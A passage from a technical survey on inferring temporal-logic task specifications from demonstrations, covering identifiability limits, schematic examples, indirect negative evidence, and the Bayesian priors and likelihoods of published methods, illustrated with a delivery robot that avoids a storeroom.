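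The eight conjunctions of F delivered, G ¬storeroom and ¬delivered U charged form such a class. The trace {storeroom}, {delivered} is a tell-tale for F delivered because it violates both other requirements. The conjunction of all three needs no example traces, because no formula in the class is stricter. After the five deliveries, the learner therefore returns the full conjunction, including the ban on the storeroom.

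If the demonstrator has no preference about the storeroom but never happens to go there, the learner will keep the ban forever. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the demonstrations omit deliveries by way of the storeroom, which the real specification allows, and so are not a text for it. The guarantee requires the demonstrations to include, for every wrong candidate that is not simply more permissive than the real specification, at least one acceptable trace that the candidate rejects. For the delivery robot, these traces would include pointless visits to the storeroom and deliveries on a low battery that was never charged, which someone demonstrating the task well has good reason to leave out.

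### What labels can and cannot settle

Negative examples remove Gold's obstacle. The learner can go through a list of all the formulas and name the first one that fits every labelled example so far. If it eventually sees every finite trace with its correct label, some example will contradict each wrong formula listed before the right one, and the learner will settle on the right one.

Someone who writes examples to explain a formula might want a finite set of labelled traces that only one formula in the class fits, up to equivalence. Such a set would work for every learner, whatever its preferences. Ten Cate and colleagues investigated when such sets exist and found that, for finite traces, they usually don't.

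Take F p and the deadline formulas Dₙ again, and suppose that someone has labelled a finite set of traces according to F p. Each positive example has a step at which p first occurs. Let N be the latest of these steps. Then D_N accepts every positive example, and it rejects every negative one because the negative examples never contain p. Both D_N and F p therefore fit the whole set. For any n, a positive example in which p first occurs after n + 1 empty steps rules out Dₙ, but it is consistent with every longer deadline.

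Their second example uses only the operators F and ∧. Let p mean that the robot is at the recipient's desk, and q that the recipient is there. The formula F (p ∧ q) requires them to be there together at some step. The alternatives have the form F (p ∧ F (q ∧ F (p ∧ …))), where p and q alternate k times. A robot and a recipient who are never at the desk together can still satisfy such a formula if they alternate there often enough.

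Every positive example of F (p ∧ q) also satisfies all these rivals, because F counts the present step, so a single step where p and q both hold counts as all k turns. In a negative example, p and q never hold together, so each turn needs a later step than the one before. If the longest negative example has ℓ steps, the rival with ℓ + 1 turns rejects every negative example and therefore fits the whole set. The negative examples are too short to rule it out, just as the positive examples were too short to rule out the deadline formulas.

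ten Cate and colleagues classify fragments of LTL, over two or more propositions, by the operators they allow. They find six maximal fragments in which every formula has a finite characterising set. One allows X, "and", *true* and a strict "eventually" that ignores the present step. Another allows only X and "not". None of the six contains both "and" and "or", and leaving one of them out is often not enough. With only X and "or", for example, no finite set separates p from all the formulas p ∨ Xⁿ p, because n can exceed the length of every example, and on those examples Xⁿ p is then false.

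They also exclude every fragment that contains U, but their argument for U alone has a gap. They compare (p U q) U r with the formulas p U (q U (p U … r)), which limit how often p and q alternate, and conclude that no finite sample can separate the first from all the others. The single trace {p}, {r} does so. It violates (p U q) U r because q never holds, and it satisfies all the other formulas that contain at least one alternation. Full LTL is still excluded by the arguments about F with "and" and about X with "or".

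Limiting formula size helps here too, because it leaves a finite class of formulas, and singling one out takes at most one distinguishing trace for each rival. But the set of traces depends on the limit, since a higher limit admits formulas with later deadlines and more alternations, which take longer traces to rule out.

A fixed order of preference helps more. Ten Cate and colleagues show that every LTL formula over finite traces has a characteristic sample for a suitable learner, meaning a finite labelled set from which the learner infers the correct formula and keeps it when given further correct examples. One such learner goes through a list of formulas in order, so its characteristic sample has to rule out only the formulas earlier in the list. If F p comes before every Dₙ with n > 0, the learner chooses F p over all those deadlines without any evidence against them. If the true task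 has a deadline, a negative example in which p comes too late corrects the choice. Positive examples alone could not correct it.

A set of examples can determine a formula that no known algorithm is sure to find quickly. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, show that finding the smallest formula that separates positive from negative traces is NP-complete for most of the negation-free fragments without U. The fragment with only X and "and" is among the hard ones, although each of its formulas has a finite characterising set.

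### Examples with a variable length

Both worked examples depend on every trace being finite. A negative example in which {p} and {q} alternate forever removes the difficulty with F (p ∧ q), because it satisfies all the rival formulas. For F p, ten Cate and colleagues use a trace in which p holds after infinitely many empty steps. This trace satisfies F p and violates every deadline, but no robot can produce it.

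Their practical substitute is the schematic example, a pattern that stands for a whole family of finite traces. Each position in the pattern holds a condition on the propositions, and a starred part may occur any number of times, including zero. Stars may not be nested, and the pattern cannot branch into alternatives. A formula fits a positive schematic example only if it accepts every trace in the family, and fits a negative one only if it rejects them all. The positive pattern ∅\* {p}, any number of empty steps followed by p, excludes every Dₙ because, for each n, its family contains a trace with n + 1 empty steps.

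Two patterns are enough to single out F (p ∧ q) among all LTL formulas over p and q on finite traces. The positive one is true\* (p ∧ q) true\*, which covers every trace with a meeting. The negative one is (¬p ∨ ¬q)\*, which covers every trace without one. Between them they label all finite traces, so no rival remains. The same method works for the delivery robot. For F delivered ∧ G ¬storeroom, three patterns are sufficient:

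| Label | Pattern | Runs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (¬storeroom)\* (delivered ∧ ¬storeroom) (¬storeroom)\* | the parcel arrives and the robot never enters the storeroom |
| Negative | true\* storeroom true\* | the robot enters the storeroom at some step |
| Negative | (¬delivered)\* | the parcel never arrives |

ten Cate and colleagues prove that finite sets of schematic examples can characterise every formula built from propositions with strict "eventually", "and", "or", *true* and *false*. This covers goals and combinations of goals, including goals in sequence, but the fragment has no negation and so cannot express a ban, even though particular bans do have characterising patterns, as in the table. For the whole of LTL over finite traces they believe that schematic examples are not enough, but they have no proof. Their general construction can also produce very large sets,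 with a size that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Schematic examples also have to come from someone who knows the task. A camera can record one run that avoids the storeroom, but it can't show that every run through the storeroom is unacceptable. Anyone who can label the second row of the table already knows that the storeroom is forbidden, so schematic examples are more useful for communicating or checking a specification than for discovering one.

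### When absence becomes evidence

Gold's proof relies on a demonstrator who can withhold any trace for as long as it takes to mislead the learner, which ordinary demonstrators do not do. If their runs are drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution, the long absence of a behaviour becomes evidence against formulas that allow it. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence. The probabilistic approach is nearly as old as Gold's theorem and goes back to Horning's *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), which uses grammars that give each sentence a probability.

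Clark and Lappin (2009), in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, separate two steps in inferring that a phrase is ungrammatical because it never occurs. A child hears "I am" and "he is" followed by an adjective thousands of times, but never "he am". The first step is to infer from this absence that "he am" has a low probability, and the second is to infer from the low probability that it is ungrammatical. The first step is ordinary statistics, and it holds if the examples are independent draws from one distribution. It also holds under weaker assumptions, as long as observed frequencies settle quickly towards the true probabilities.

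The second step requires the learner to know more than that permitted strings have a probability above zero and forbidden ones do not. After n examples without a certain string, the learner can conclude that its probability is probably below about 1/n. This bound never reaches zero, and a permitted string may be rarer still. Clark and Lappin report that Angluin found in 1988 that random examples do not help if the distribution is unrestricted. Given a sequence of examples on which a learner fails, one can construct a distribution on which it also fails.

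The missing assumption is a lower bound on how often permitted behaviour occurs. The bound has to vary between strings, because a fixed bound ε would allow at most 1/ε permitted strings. Clark and Lappin use a bound g_D(w) that depends on the string w and the distribution D, and treat w as permitted exactly when its probability exceeds g_D(w). One g they suggest shrinks exponentially with the length of the string. If the estimated probability of w is below the estimated bound by more than the combined error of the two estimates, the learner can conclude that w is forbidden. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, had earlier constructed a learner for random positive examples that relies on a computable lower bound for the probability of each string in each language. Such a bound would also help with deadlines. If, under F p, p would first occur after step 10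 in at least one run in twenty, then several hundred runs without such a late first occurrence are strong evidence for a deadline.

With demonstrations, the learner has to apply the bound to groups of traces, because there are about 10⁵⁴ possible traces of 60 steps over three propositions, and almost all of them will be missing from any collection, whether the task permits them or not. The useful group here is the set of all runs that enter the storeroom. Suppose that a demonstrator with no rule about the storeroom would enter it with probability at least q on each run, independently of the other runs. Then, as with the faulty lock, the probability of n runs without a visit is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1, this bound is 0.59 for the five deliveries, so they are hardly any evidence of a ban. Getting the bound below 0.01 takes 44 runs if q is 0.1, and 459 runs if q is 0.01.

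A value for q is hard to justify because it describes what the demonstrator would have done if the storeroom had been allowed. A robot that always takes the shortest route may have a q near zero in one building and a large q in another. Methods that score formulas by likelihood can get q from a model of the environment, but they also have to assume something about how the demonstrator chooses among permitted routes. The runs may also not be independent. If somebody had locked the storeroom on the afternoon of the recordings, the five runs would be closer to one observation than to five.

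Clark and Lappin also identify an assumption that any such learner needs, the disjoint distribution assumption, under which no distribution of examples may be possible for two different languages. For demonstrations, this means that people with different specifications must behave differently often enough to be noticed. A demonstrator who stays out of the storeroom from habit may produce the same distribution of traces as one who obeys a ban. Even a learner who knew the probability of every trace could not then tell them apart.

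Mistakes weaken the evidence that a string or action is permitted. Children hear some ungrammatical sentences, and a careless demonstrator may sometimes enter a forbidden storeroom. Clark and Lappin therefore count a string as permitted only if it occurs often enough to put its probability above the bound. By this standard, one visit to the storeroom is not enough to refute the ban, though it would be if every demonstration were acceptable.

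Indirect negative evidence applies only to behaviour that would be common if the task allowed it. Evacuating the building is uncommon even for a robot that must leave whenever an alarm rings. If an alarm rings in one run out of ten thousand, a demonstrator who always obeys this rule still has about a 90% chance of completing a thousand runs without evacuating.

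## Choosing the candidate formulas and their prior probabilities

A learner choosing from a finite list of candidate formulas can succeed from acceptable runs alone, provided that the right formula is on the list and the runs are varied enough. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) creates this list by fixing the overall shape of the formula and letting the learner fill in the details. It gives each formula of that shape a prior probability, meaning its probability before any demonstration, and uses Bayes' theorem to update that probability from the demonstrations. The later extension by Shah and colleagues adds unacceptable runs but keeps the same shape and priors. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) also uses the same shape.

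### The template

Every candidate has the form φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order, where each part is a conjunction of clauses of one kind. One test task, laying a dinner table with up to eight pieces without touching a centrepiece, has clauses of all three kinds.

| Part | Form of a clause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | G τ | the demonstrator's wrists stay clear of the centrepiece at every step |
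| Eventual | π → F ω | if the menu includes dessert, the dessert spoon reaches its place |
| Ordering | π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁) | if the meal needs a large plate, the small plate waits until the large one is in place |

Here τ is a condition to preserve, ω is true when a subtask is complete, and π is true when the subtask applies. The user supplies a list of conditions that might have to hold throughout, a list of possible subtasks, and the π for each subtask. The learner then selects from the two lists and chooses an order.

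The ordering clauses come from a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run between subtasks and never form a loop. There is one clause for each pair of subtasks in which a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The sequence large plate, small plate, bowl therefore gives three clauses. The clause that puts the large plate before the bowl follows from the other two when the meal needs all three pieces. It matters when the meal needs no small plate, because the clause that puts the small plate before the bowl then has no effect.

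Each π is evaluated only at the first step of a run, so the template cannot express G (alarm → F evacuate), where the alarm may ring at any time. The problem of goals whose trigger never occurred also remains, since meals without dessert give no evidence about the dessert spoon.

Shah and colleagues also print an unusually strict definition of U, which requires ω₁ to hold at some later step where ω₂ is still false. Taken literally, this would make the fourth delivery, {charged}, {charged, delivered}, violate ¬delivered U charged, a formula it satisfies under the standard definition.

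### Drawing a formula at random

Each prior is a short program that makes random choices and returns a formula, and a formula's prior probability is the probability that the program returns it. For the global and eventual parts, the program goes through the user's lists and includes each clause independently with probability 0.8, which favours demanding specifications. With five conditions and five subtasks, about 11% of draws include all ten clauses, and about one in ten million includes none.

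For the ordering part, Shah and colleagues offer three programs:

- One chain. The program puts all the subtasks in a single sequence, with every sequence equally likely.
- Sets of chains. It starts from a random sequence and, after each subtask, begins a new chain with probability 0.3. Subtasks in different chains may occur in either order.
- Forest. It inserts the subtasks one at a time into a collection of trees, where each subtask must precede everything below it. A new subtask starts its own tree with weight 5, or joins an existing tree with a weight equal to the number of subtasks in that tree. If it joins one, the program repeats the choice among the branches below the root.

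Suppose the delivery robot's five possible subtasks are collecting the parcel, charging, delivering, getting a signature and parking. The forest program has so far built two trees, *collect → deliver* and *charge*, where the arrow means "before". The next subtask, *sign*, starts a new tree with probability 5/8, goes below *charge* with probability 1/8 and joins the *collect* tree with probability 2/8. If it joins the *collect* tree, it goes below *deliver* with probability 1/6 and beside it with probability 5/6. The last two columns of the table below follow from the printed algorithms and settings.

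| Prior | Example of a draw | Possible orderings of five subtasks | Average number of ordering clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | charge → collect → deliver → sign → park | 120 | 10 |
| Sets of chains | collect → deliver → sign; charge → park | 501 | 5.2 |
| Forest | collect → deliver → sign; collect → park; charge | 1,296 | 1.3 |

The choice of program can determine what the learner concludes. Suppose *charged* and *delivered* are the only subtasks in the five recorded deliveries. All five runs break the rule that delivery comes first, so the remaining candidates are "charge first" and no ordering. Before the learner scores how well these two explain the data, the probability of "charge first" is 100% with one chain, 54% with sets of chains and 9% with the forest.

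Shah and colleagues conclude from their experiments that enough evidence can overcome the bias of a prior, but this holds only for formulas to which the prior gives nonzero probability. In one experiment, the agent had to visit three of five waypoints in a fixed order and could visit the other two at any time. The single-chain prior gives that specification zero probability, so they could not use that prior in this experiment.

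All three programs exclude a common kind of task, in which one step must wait for two others that may come in either order. If the robot must both charge and collect the parcel before delivering it, then *deliver* has two direct predecessors, but a tree allows each subtask only one. The learner must either impose an unnecessary order on charging and collecting or omit the requirement that one of them come before delivery. There are 4,231 ways to order five subtasks fully or partly, and the forest covers fewer than a third of them.

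In NIPS's published reviews of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), a reviewer asked why the paper did not merge its three priors into one that picks a program at random for each draw. The merged prior would save the user from guessing the structure of the task, but it would add no new orderings, since every chain is a set of chains and every set of chains is a forest.

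Shah and colleagues say that the forest prior favours longer chains than the sets-of-chains prior does, and that this explains the additional orderings the forest prior produced in their experiments. The printed algorithms and settings imply the reverse. A single chain of all five subtasks makes up 24% of draws from the sets-of-chains program, but only about one in 900,000 draws from the forest program. Either the program they ran differed from the printed one, or the additional orderings came from another part of the model.

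### Sorting goals from constraints by hand

The user's two lists largely determine what kind of requirement each proposition can become. A condition on the first list can become a permanent constraint, a subtask on the second can become a goal, and either can be left out. In each of the three test domains, people sorted the propositions into these lists before inference began. For a simulated agent, they put threats to avoid on the first list and waypoints to visit on the second. For the dinner table, they put the centrepiece on the first and the pieces on the second. For simulated air-combat exercises, they put limits on friendly losses and attacks on the strike aircraft on the first, and enemy losses, weapon release and hitting the target on the second.

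If we ignore ordering clauses and assume that any visit would be required unconditionally, the sorting affects the prior probabilities for the storeroom as follows.

| What the user lists | Prohibition | Goal | No requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬storeroom as a condition to preserve | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| storeroom as a subtask | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| both | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

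The model treats each trace as either satisfying or violating a formula, and so treats the demonstrations as complete. If the user lists ¬storeroom as a condition, the model gives a ban on entering the storeroom a probability of at least 0.8 after the five deliveries, because no run violates it. If the user instead lists the storeroom as a subtask, the model infers no requirement to visit it, because every run violates that goal. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the user listed.

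Listing the storeroom in both places allows all three readings, but the independent draws then give the contradiction G ¬storeroom ∧ F storeroom a prior probability of 0.64. The deliveries rule out the contradiction and the goal, leaving the ban at 0.16 and no requirement at 0.04, the same four-to-one ratio as before. The setting of 0.8 therefore still favours the ban, even though the user has expressed no opinion about the storeroom.

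Ordering clauses are an exception to the sorting, because they can forbid a subtask for part of a run. Suppose that *charged*, *delivered* and *storeroom* are all subtasks and the prior allows only formulas that order them in a single chain. No delivery includes a visit to the storeroom, so the storeroom must come last, and the only chain that fits is charge → deliver → storeroom. This chain contains the clause ¬storeroom U delivered, which bars the robot from the storeroom until the parcel has arrived. With this prior, no candidate leaves the robot free to visit the storeroom at any time or not at all.

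The user also has to define each condition τ so that it is true when the agent complies, because the template includes G τ but not G ¬τ. Shah and colleagues originally defined a threat's τ as true when the agent enters the zone around the threat. Under that definition, G τ would require the agent to stay inside the zone throughout the run. Demonstrations that avoid the threat violate this clause, so a learner that used the definition as printed would discard the clause and could not express the ban on entering the zone. Their extension corrects the definition by making τ true when the agent keeps its distance from the threat.

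### Strong and weak ordering

Because U is the strong "until", the clause ¬ω₂ U ω₁ combines the ordering ¬ω₂ W ω₁ with the goal F ω₁. The learner can therefore leave a subtask out of φ_eventual and still require it through φ_order. With five applicable subtasks and one chain, a given subtask is optional only if φ_eventual omits it (probability 0.2) and it comes last in the chain (probability 1/5). The probability that it is required is therefore 0.96, higher than the 0.8 probability that φ_eventual includes it. The probability of being required is 0.91 for sets of chains and 0.84 for the forest.

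Shah and colleagues based their template on a catalogue of common properties that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published in 1999. The catalogue's list of formulas, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, writes "S precedes P" in the weak form, ¬P W S. It also has a third variant, F R → (¬P U R), which keeps P false before an event R only in runs where R occurs. The three variants agree on runs where the first event occurs and differ on runs where it doesn't. In this table, charging should come before delivery.

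| Complete run | ¬delivered U charged | ¬delivered W charged | F charged → (¬delivered U charged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| charges, then delivers | true | true | true |
| charges, never delivers | true | true | true |
| does neither | false | true | true |
| delivers, never charges | false | false | true |
| delivers, then charges | false | false | false |

The strong form does no harm when the task requires the first event anyway. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, give the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. The formula F (kitchen ∧ F office) requires a visit to the kitchen followed by one to the office, but it also accepts a robot that goes to the office before the kitchen and then returns to the office. Adding ¬office U kitchen rules this out. The first formula already requires a visit to the kitchen,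 so the weak form would work equally well. The strong form also appears in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), as a pattern called "avoid until".

Shah and colleagues' experiments could not reveal the difference for the same reason. Their simulated agent had to visit every accessible waypoint, and their table-setters had to place every piece the meal called for.

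The difference matters for optional subtasks. Suppose that anyone who enters the storeroom must first sign a register, but most deliveries involve neither. The five recorded runs then satisfy ¬storeroom W signed and violate ¬storeroom U signed. A learner restricted to the strong form must therefore reject a real ordering requirement along with the unwanted goal of signing.

Replacing U with W in the template would separate the two demands. The eventual part would determine whether a subtask has to happen, with the intended probability of 0.8, and the ordering part would determine only what comes first. But a weak ordering is easier to satisfy. The robot never enters the storeroom, so the same five runs also satisfy ¬storeroom W p for any proposition p, and the learner would have to choose among many orderings for which it has no evidence.

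### Other classes of candidates

Engineers write many more kinds of clause than the three in the template of Shah and colleagues, which cannot express patrols that must keep returning to a place. Menghi and colleagues derived 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature, and these patterns could produce 1,154 of the 1,251 formal specifications they collected. Larger catalogues have gaps too. The catalogue in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* does not cover four of the paper's reference formulas, because they combine propositions in ways that its patterns exclude. One of the four bans being at a certain house while a certain proposition about a bottle holds. In Shah and colleagues' template, the user could define a single proposition for such a combination, but would have to think of it beforehand.

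Other classes of formulas do not require sorting into goals and constraints. The table compares these classes on the three readings of the storeroom, where the rest of the task is the formula F delivered.

| Candidate class | F delivered ∧ G ¬storeroom | F delivered ∧ F storeroom | F delivered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template of Shah and colleagues | if the user lists ¬storeroom as a condition | if the user lists storeroom as a subtask | yes, except when storeroom is a subtask in a single chain |
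| Past-time grammar | yes, if F delivered is already known | yes, if F delivered is already known | yes |
| LTL up to a size limit | from 6 symbols | from 5 symbols | from 2 symbols |
| Automata up to a size limit | from 3 states | from 4 states | from 2 states |

The past-time grammar comes from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. Its formulas look back from the last step of a fixed-length run. H a means that a has held at every step so far, P a that it has held at least once, and a S b that a has held since b last did. Every formula starts with H or P, followed by a condition or an implication between two conditions. Each condition involves at most two propositions, possibly negated. With the four colours of their grid world as propositions, this gives 930 candidates after trivially false formulas are removed. The candidate set also always includes *true*.

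For a complete run, H ¬storeroom expresses the prohibition, P storeroom expresses the goal, and *true* adds no requirement, so the grammar covers all three readings. But it cannot join an H formula and a P formula with "and", so no candidate can combine a delivery goal with a storeroom ban. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the robot its known requirements, recharging and avoiding lava, and joining each candidate to them with "and".

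Their prior is uniform, except that it gives probability zero to any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than an agent acting at random would. The formula *true*, which would mean that the robot has nothing further to learn, is one of more than nine hundred candidates, so its prior probability is only about 0.1%.

Roy and colleagues, among others, allow any LTL formula up to a size limit. If size counts every occurrence of a proposition or operator, the goal version of the delivery task has five symbols, and the ban has six because of its negation sign. A limit of five would exclude the ban even if nobody intended that. The difference depends on the choice of proposition. If the labelling function recorded *outside the storeroom* instead, the ban would have five symbols and the goal six.

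An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time and accepts it if the machine ends in an accepting state. Ammons and colleagues mined state machines of this general kind from software. F storeroom and G ¬storeroom can each be represented with two states, "not visited yet" and "visited". The two machines have the same transitions and differ only in which state accepts. A machine whose only state is accepting represents no requirement.

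Adding the delivery breaks this symmetry. The goal version needs four states to keep track of which of the two places the robot still has to reach. The ban needs only three, because after a visit to the storeroom it no longer matters whether the parcel arrives. A preference for small automata therefore favours the ban, whereas a preference for short formulas favours the goal. Using automata also adds candidates that no LTLf formula can express, such as a requirement to enter the storeroom an even number of times. All five deliveries satisfy this requirement too, because they make zero visits and zero is even.

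## Scoring candidate formulas against demonstrations

The likelihood, P(D | φ), is the probability that someone trying to satisfy φ would have produced the demonstrations D. For two candidates, Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior by multiplying odds:

P(φ₁ | D) / P(φ₀ | D) = [P(φ₁) / P(φ₀)] × [P(D | φ₁) / P(D | φ₀)].

Let φ₀ be F delivered and φ₁ be F delivered ∧ G ¬r, where r stands for *storeroom*. When the user's list of conditions includes ¬storeroom, the prior of Shah and colleagues favors φ₁, which bans the storeroom, by 4 to 1. All five deliveries, read as complete runs, satisfy both formulas. Their effect on the odds therefore depends entirely on the likelihood, and three published likelihoods give very different results.

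### Pass or fail

The true likelihood depends on how the environment works and how the demonstrator behaves. Shah and colleagues wanted a method that needs no knowledge of either, so they proposed two substitutes that depend only on the formula and the trace. The complexity-independent likelihood, which they took from work by Tenenbaum (2000), is

P(trace | φ) = 1 − ε if the trace satisfies φ, and ε if it does not,

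where ε is a small number. Each delivery then has the same likelihood under both formulas, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 after five runs or five thousand. One acceptable run through the storeroom would divide them by (1 − ε)/ε. Demonstrations can therefore count against a formula they violate, but they cannot separate the formulas that fit, and the prior alone decides between those.

This likelihood is not a true probability distribution. The probabilities of all possible traces must add up to 1, but if every trace that φ allows had probability 1 − ε, the total would exceed 1 whenever φ allows more than one trace. In a true distribution, the allowed traces share the available probability, so each is more probable when there are fewer of them.

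### A factor of two for every clause

Tenenbaum called this effect the size principle. If a demonstrator picks at random among the |φ| traces that a formula allows, each trace has probability 1/|φ|, and n independent demonstrations have probability 1/|φ|ⁿ. Suppose F delivered allows 1,000 traces, of which 600 avoid the storeroom. Each run that avoids the storeroom then favours the formula that also bans entering it by 1,000 to 600, and five such runs favour that formula by about 13 to 1.

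Counting traces requires a model of the environment, so Shah and colleagues count clauses instead. A conjunction of N clauses has 2ᴺ possible combinations of true and false, and only one makes the whole formula true. They treat all combinations as equally likely, which gives the complexity-based likelihood. It is proportional to 2ᴺ for a trace that satisfies the formula and to ε for one that does not. The ban adds one clause, so each delivery doubles the odds in favour of the ban. Five deliveries multiply the odds by 32, from 4:1 to 128:1.

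Real clauses are not independent, and they don't each hold by chance half the time. The clause that requires a dessert spoon when the menu includes dessert is automatically true at a meal without dessert, yet it still adds a factor of two. Five such meals raise the odds of the dessert rule 32-fold, although nobody had a chance to break it. Clauses can also overlap. A chain of five subtasks produces ten ordering clauses, which together contribute a factor of 1,024 for each demonstration. If a demonstrator with no rule did the subtasks in random order, any particular order would come up once in 120 runs, so the factor should be 120. Over five demonstrations, the clause count overstates the evidence for the chain about 45,000-fold.

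A rejected run that violates φ has a likelihood proportional to 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1), which is 2 for one clause, 4/3 for two and almost 1 for ten. A rejected run that never delivers the parcel therefore lowers the odds for the ban by a third, because the shorter formula, F delivered, already explains the rejection. A rejected run that delivers the parcel by going through the storeroom is close to proof of the ban, because it satisfies F delivered and so has a likelihood of only ε under that formula.

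The printed value of ε is 4 log 2 times the number of clauses the template could contain. With five conditions and five subtasks, this is about 55, which cannot be a probability. If 55 is instead the magnitude of ε's logarithm, one violation cancels four fitting demonstrations, as Shah and colleagues intended. A single doubtful clause would then be penalized much more heavily, because each fitting demonstration only doubles the clause's odds and more than 80 would be needed to offset one violation. This reading is hard to reconcile with their table-setting experiment, where the most probable formula contained an ordering that four of 71 demonstrations violated, unless those four also violated the rest of the formula.

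### Comparing the demonstrator with random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a model of the environment. Their likelihood depends on two numbers for each formula φ. The success rate, s, is the probability that the demonstrator satisfies φ. The random satisfaction rate, ρ, is the probability that an agent choosing actions uniformly at random would satisfy it.

The derivation starts from the weight w(ξ) of a trace ξ, the product of the probabilities with which the environment responds to each action as recorded. (A trace here includes the actions.) The principle of maximum entropy asks for the distribution that assumes nothing about the demonstrator beyond the success rate, and it has the form

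Pr(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z,

where φ(ξ) is 1 if ξ satisfies φ and 0 otherwise, and λ and Z are constants still to be found. Since φ(ξ) has only two values, two equations are enough. Let W₁ be the total weight of the traces that satisfy φ and W₀ the total weight of the rest. The satisfying traces must have total probability s and the others 1 − s:

- exp(λ) · W₁ / Z = s
- W₀ / Z = 1 − s

A satisfying trace therefore has probability w(ξ) · s/W₁, and a violating one has w(ξ) · (1 − s)/W₀. A random agent produces ξ with probability u(ξ) = w(ξ)/(W₁ + W₀), and its rate of success is ρ = W₁/(W₁ + W₀). Substituting these gives the closed form:

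- Pr(ξ | φ) = u(ξ) · s/ρ if ξ satisfies φ
- Pr(ξ | φ) = u(ξ) · (1 − s)/(1 − ρ) if it does not

The model starts with the probability of each trace under a random agent, then multiplies the probabilities of all successful traces by one factor and those of all failures by another. If random actions succeed 2% of the time and the demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time, each successful trace becomes 45 times as likely, and each failure about a tenth as likely.

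For a whole collection of demonstrations, the factors u(ξ) are the same whatever the formula and cancel in any comparison. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate s as the share of demonstrations that satisfy φ. The logarithm of the likelihood is then, apart from a constant, the number of demonstrations times

D = s ln(s/ρ) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − ρ)).

This quantity is the information gain, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one with probability ρ. It is zero when the demonstrator does no better than chance, and −ln ρ when every demonstration fits. The formula *true* always scores zero because no demonstrator can satisfy it more often than chance would.

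A strict formula that one demonstration violates can score higher than a looser formula that every demonstration satisfies. With five demonstrations, a formula with ρ = 0.01 that four of them satisfy has D ≈ 3.19, while one with ρ = 0.05 that all five satisfy has D ≈ 3.00. The stricter formula is therefore about 2.6 times as likely. This lets the method handle demonstrators who sometimes fail, without needing ε.

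A drawback of D is that it always gives a formula and its negation the same value. Five complete runs without r would count equally for G ¬r, which the demonstrator always satisfied, and for F r, which the demonstrator always failed. The prior of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues breaks the tie by excluding every formula with s < ρ, which rules out the goal in the storeroom case.

### The five deliveries under each likelihood

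All five deliveries satisfy both φ₀ and φ₁, so s = 1 for both formulas, and each run multiplies the odds for the ban by ρ(φ₀)/ρ(φ₁). This ratio is 1/a, where a is the share of random runs to the recipient that avoid the storeroom. The ratio doesn't depend on how often a random agent reaches the recipient.

| Likelihood | Factor for each delivery | Odds for the ban after five |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity-independent | 1 | 4 to 1 |
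| Complexity-based | 2 | 128 to 1 |
| Maximum entropy, a = 99% | 1.01 | 4.2 to 1 |
| Maximum entropy, a = 50% | 2 | 128 to 1 |
| Maximum entropy, a = 10% | 10 | 400,000 to 1 |

When a is 99%, the maximum-entropy likelihood takes 345 deliveries to reach the odds of 128 to 1 that the complexity-based likelihood gives after five. Only the maximum-entropy likelihood depends on whether the demonstrator had a chance to break the rule. The complexity-based likelihood is its special case in which random actions satisfy each clause half the time, independently of the others. Substituting ρ = 2⁻ᴺ into the closed form, with s = 1 for accepted runs and s = 0 for rejected ones, gives exactly the factors that Shah and colleagues use for traces with the expected outcome.

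However, a random agent is a poor model of a person who has no such rule. Suppose the storeroom is a dead end off the main corridor. A robot moving at random enters it on half of its deliveries, but a courier in a hurry never does. Five direct deliveries by the courier then push the odds in favor of a ban to 128 to 1, although the courier would have made the same deliveries without one.

Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, inferred rules for packing a box, such as keeping all objects of one colour east of another. Their method keeps a clause only if the probability that all the demonstrations would satisfy it by accident is below 5%. It estimates that probability from 100 baseline arrangements made without the rules. They compared two kinds of baseline, using randomly placed objects for 20 participants and, for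 another 15, arrangements people had made before receiving any instructions. The two groups gave similar ratings to arrangements that a computer produced from the inferred rules (p = 0.87).

This somewhat supports random baselines, but groups of this size may be too small to reveal a moderate difference, and people placing blocks have less reason to be efficient than a courier. Each of the 12 intended rules appeared in the inferred specifications for at least 74% of participants. When participants wrote the rules themselves in the formal language, the figure ranged from 0% to 86%. Neither figure includes rules that the method added by mistake.

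In the storeroom example, the method with a 5% cutoff drops the ban if a = 99%, because five deliveries would avoid the storeroom by accident with probability 0.95. It keeps the ban if a = 50%, because that probability is then only 0.03. A Bayesian with prior odds of 4 to 1 for the ban would favour it in both cases.

### Sampling formulas

The likelihood must be computed separately for each formula, and there may be far too many formulas to score them all. With one condition, eight subtasks and the forest prior, the table-setting task has about 2.4 billion candidates. Shah and colleagues therefore estimate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution without listing everything in it. The program starts with one formula and proposes a change to one or more of the random choices that produced it. It accepts the change with a probability that depends on how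 the posterior scores of the old and new formulas compare. In the long run, the fraction of steps at which it holds a given formula approaches that formula's posterior probability.

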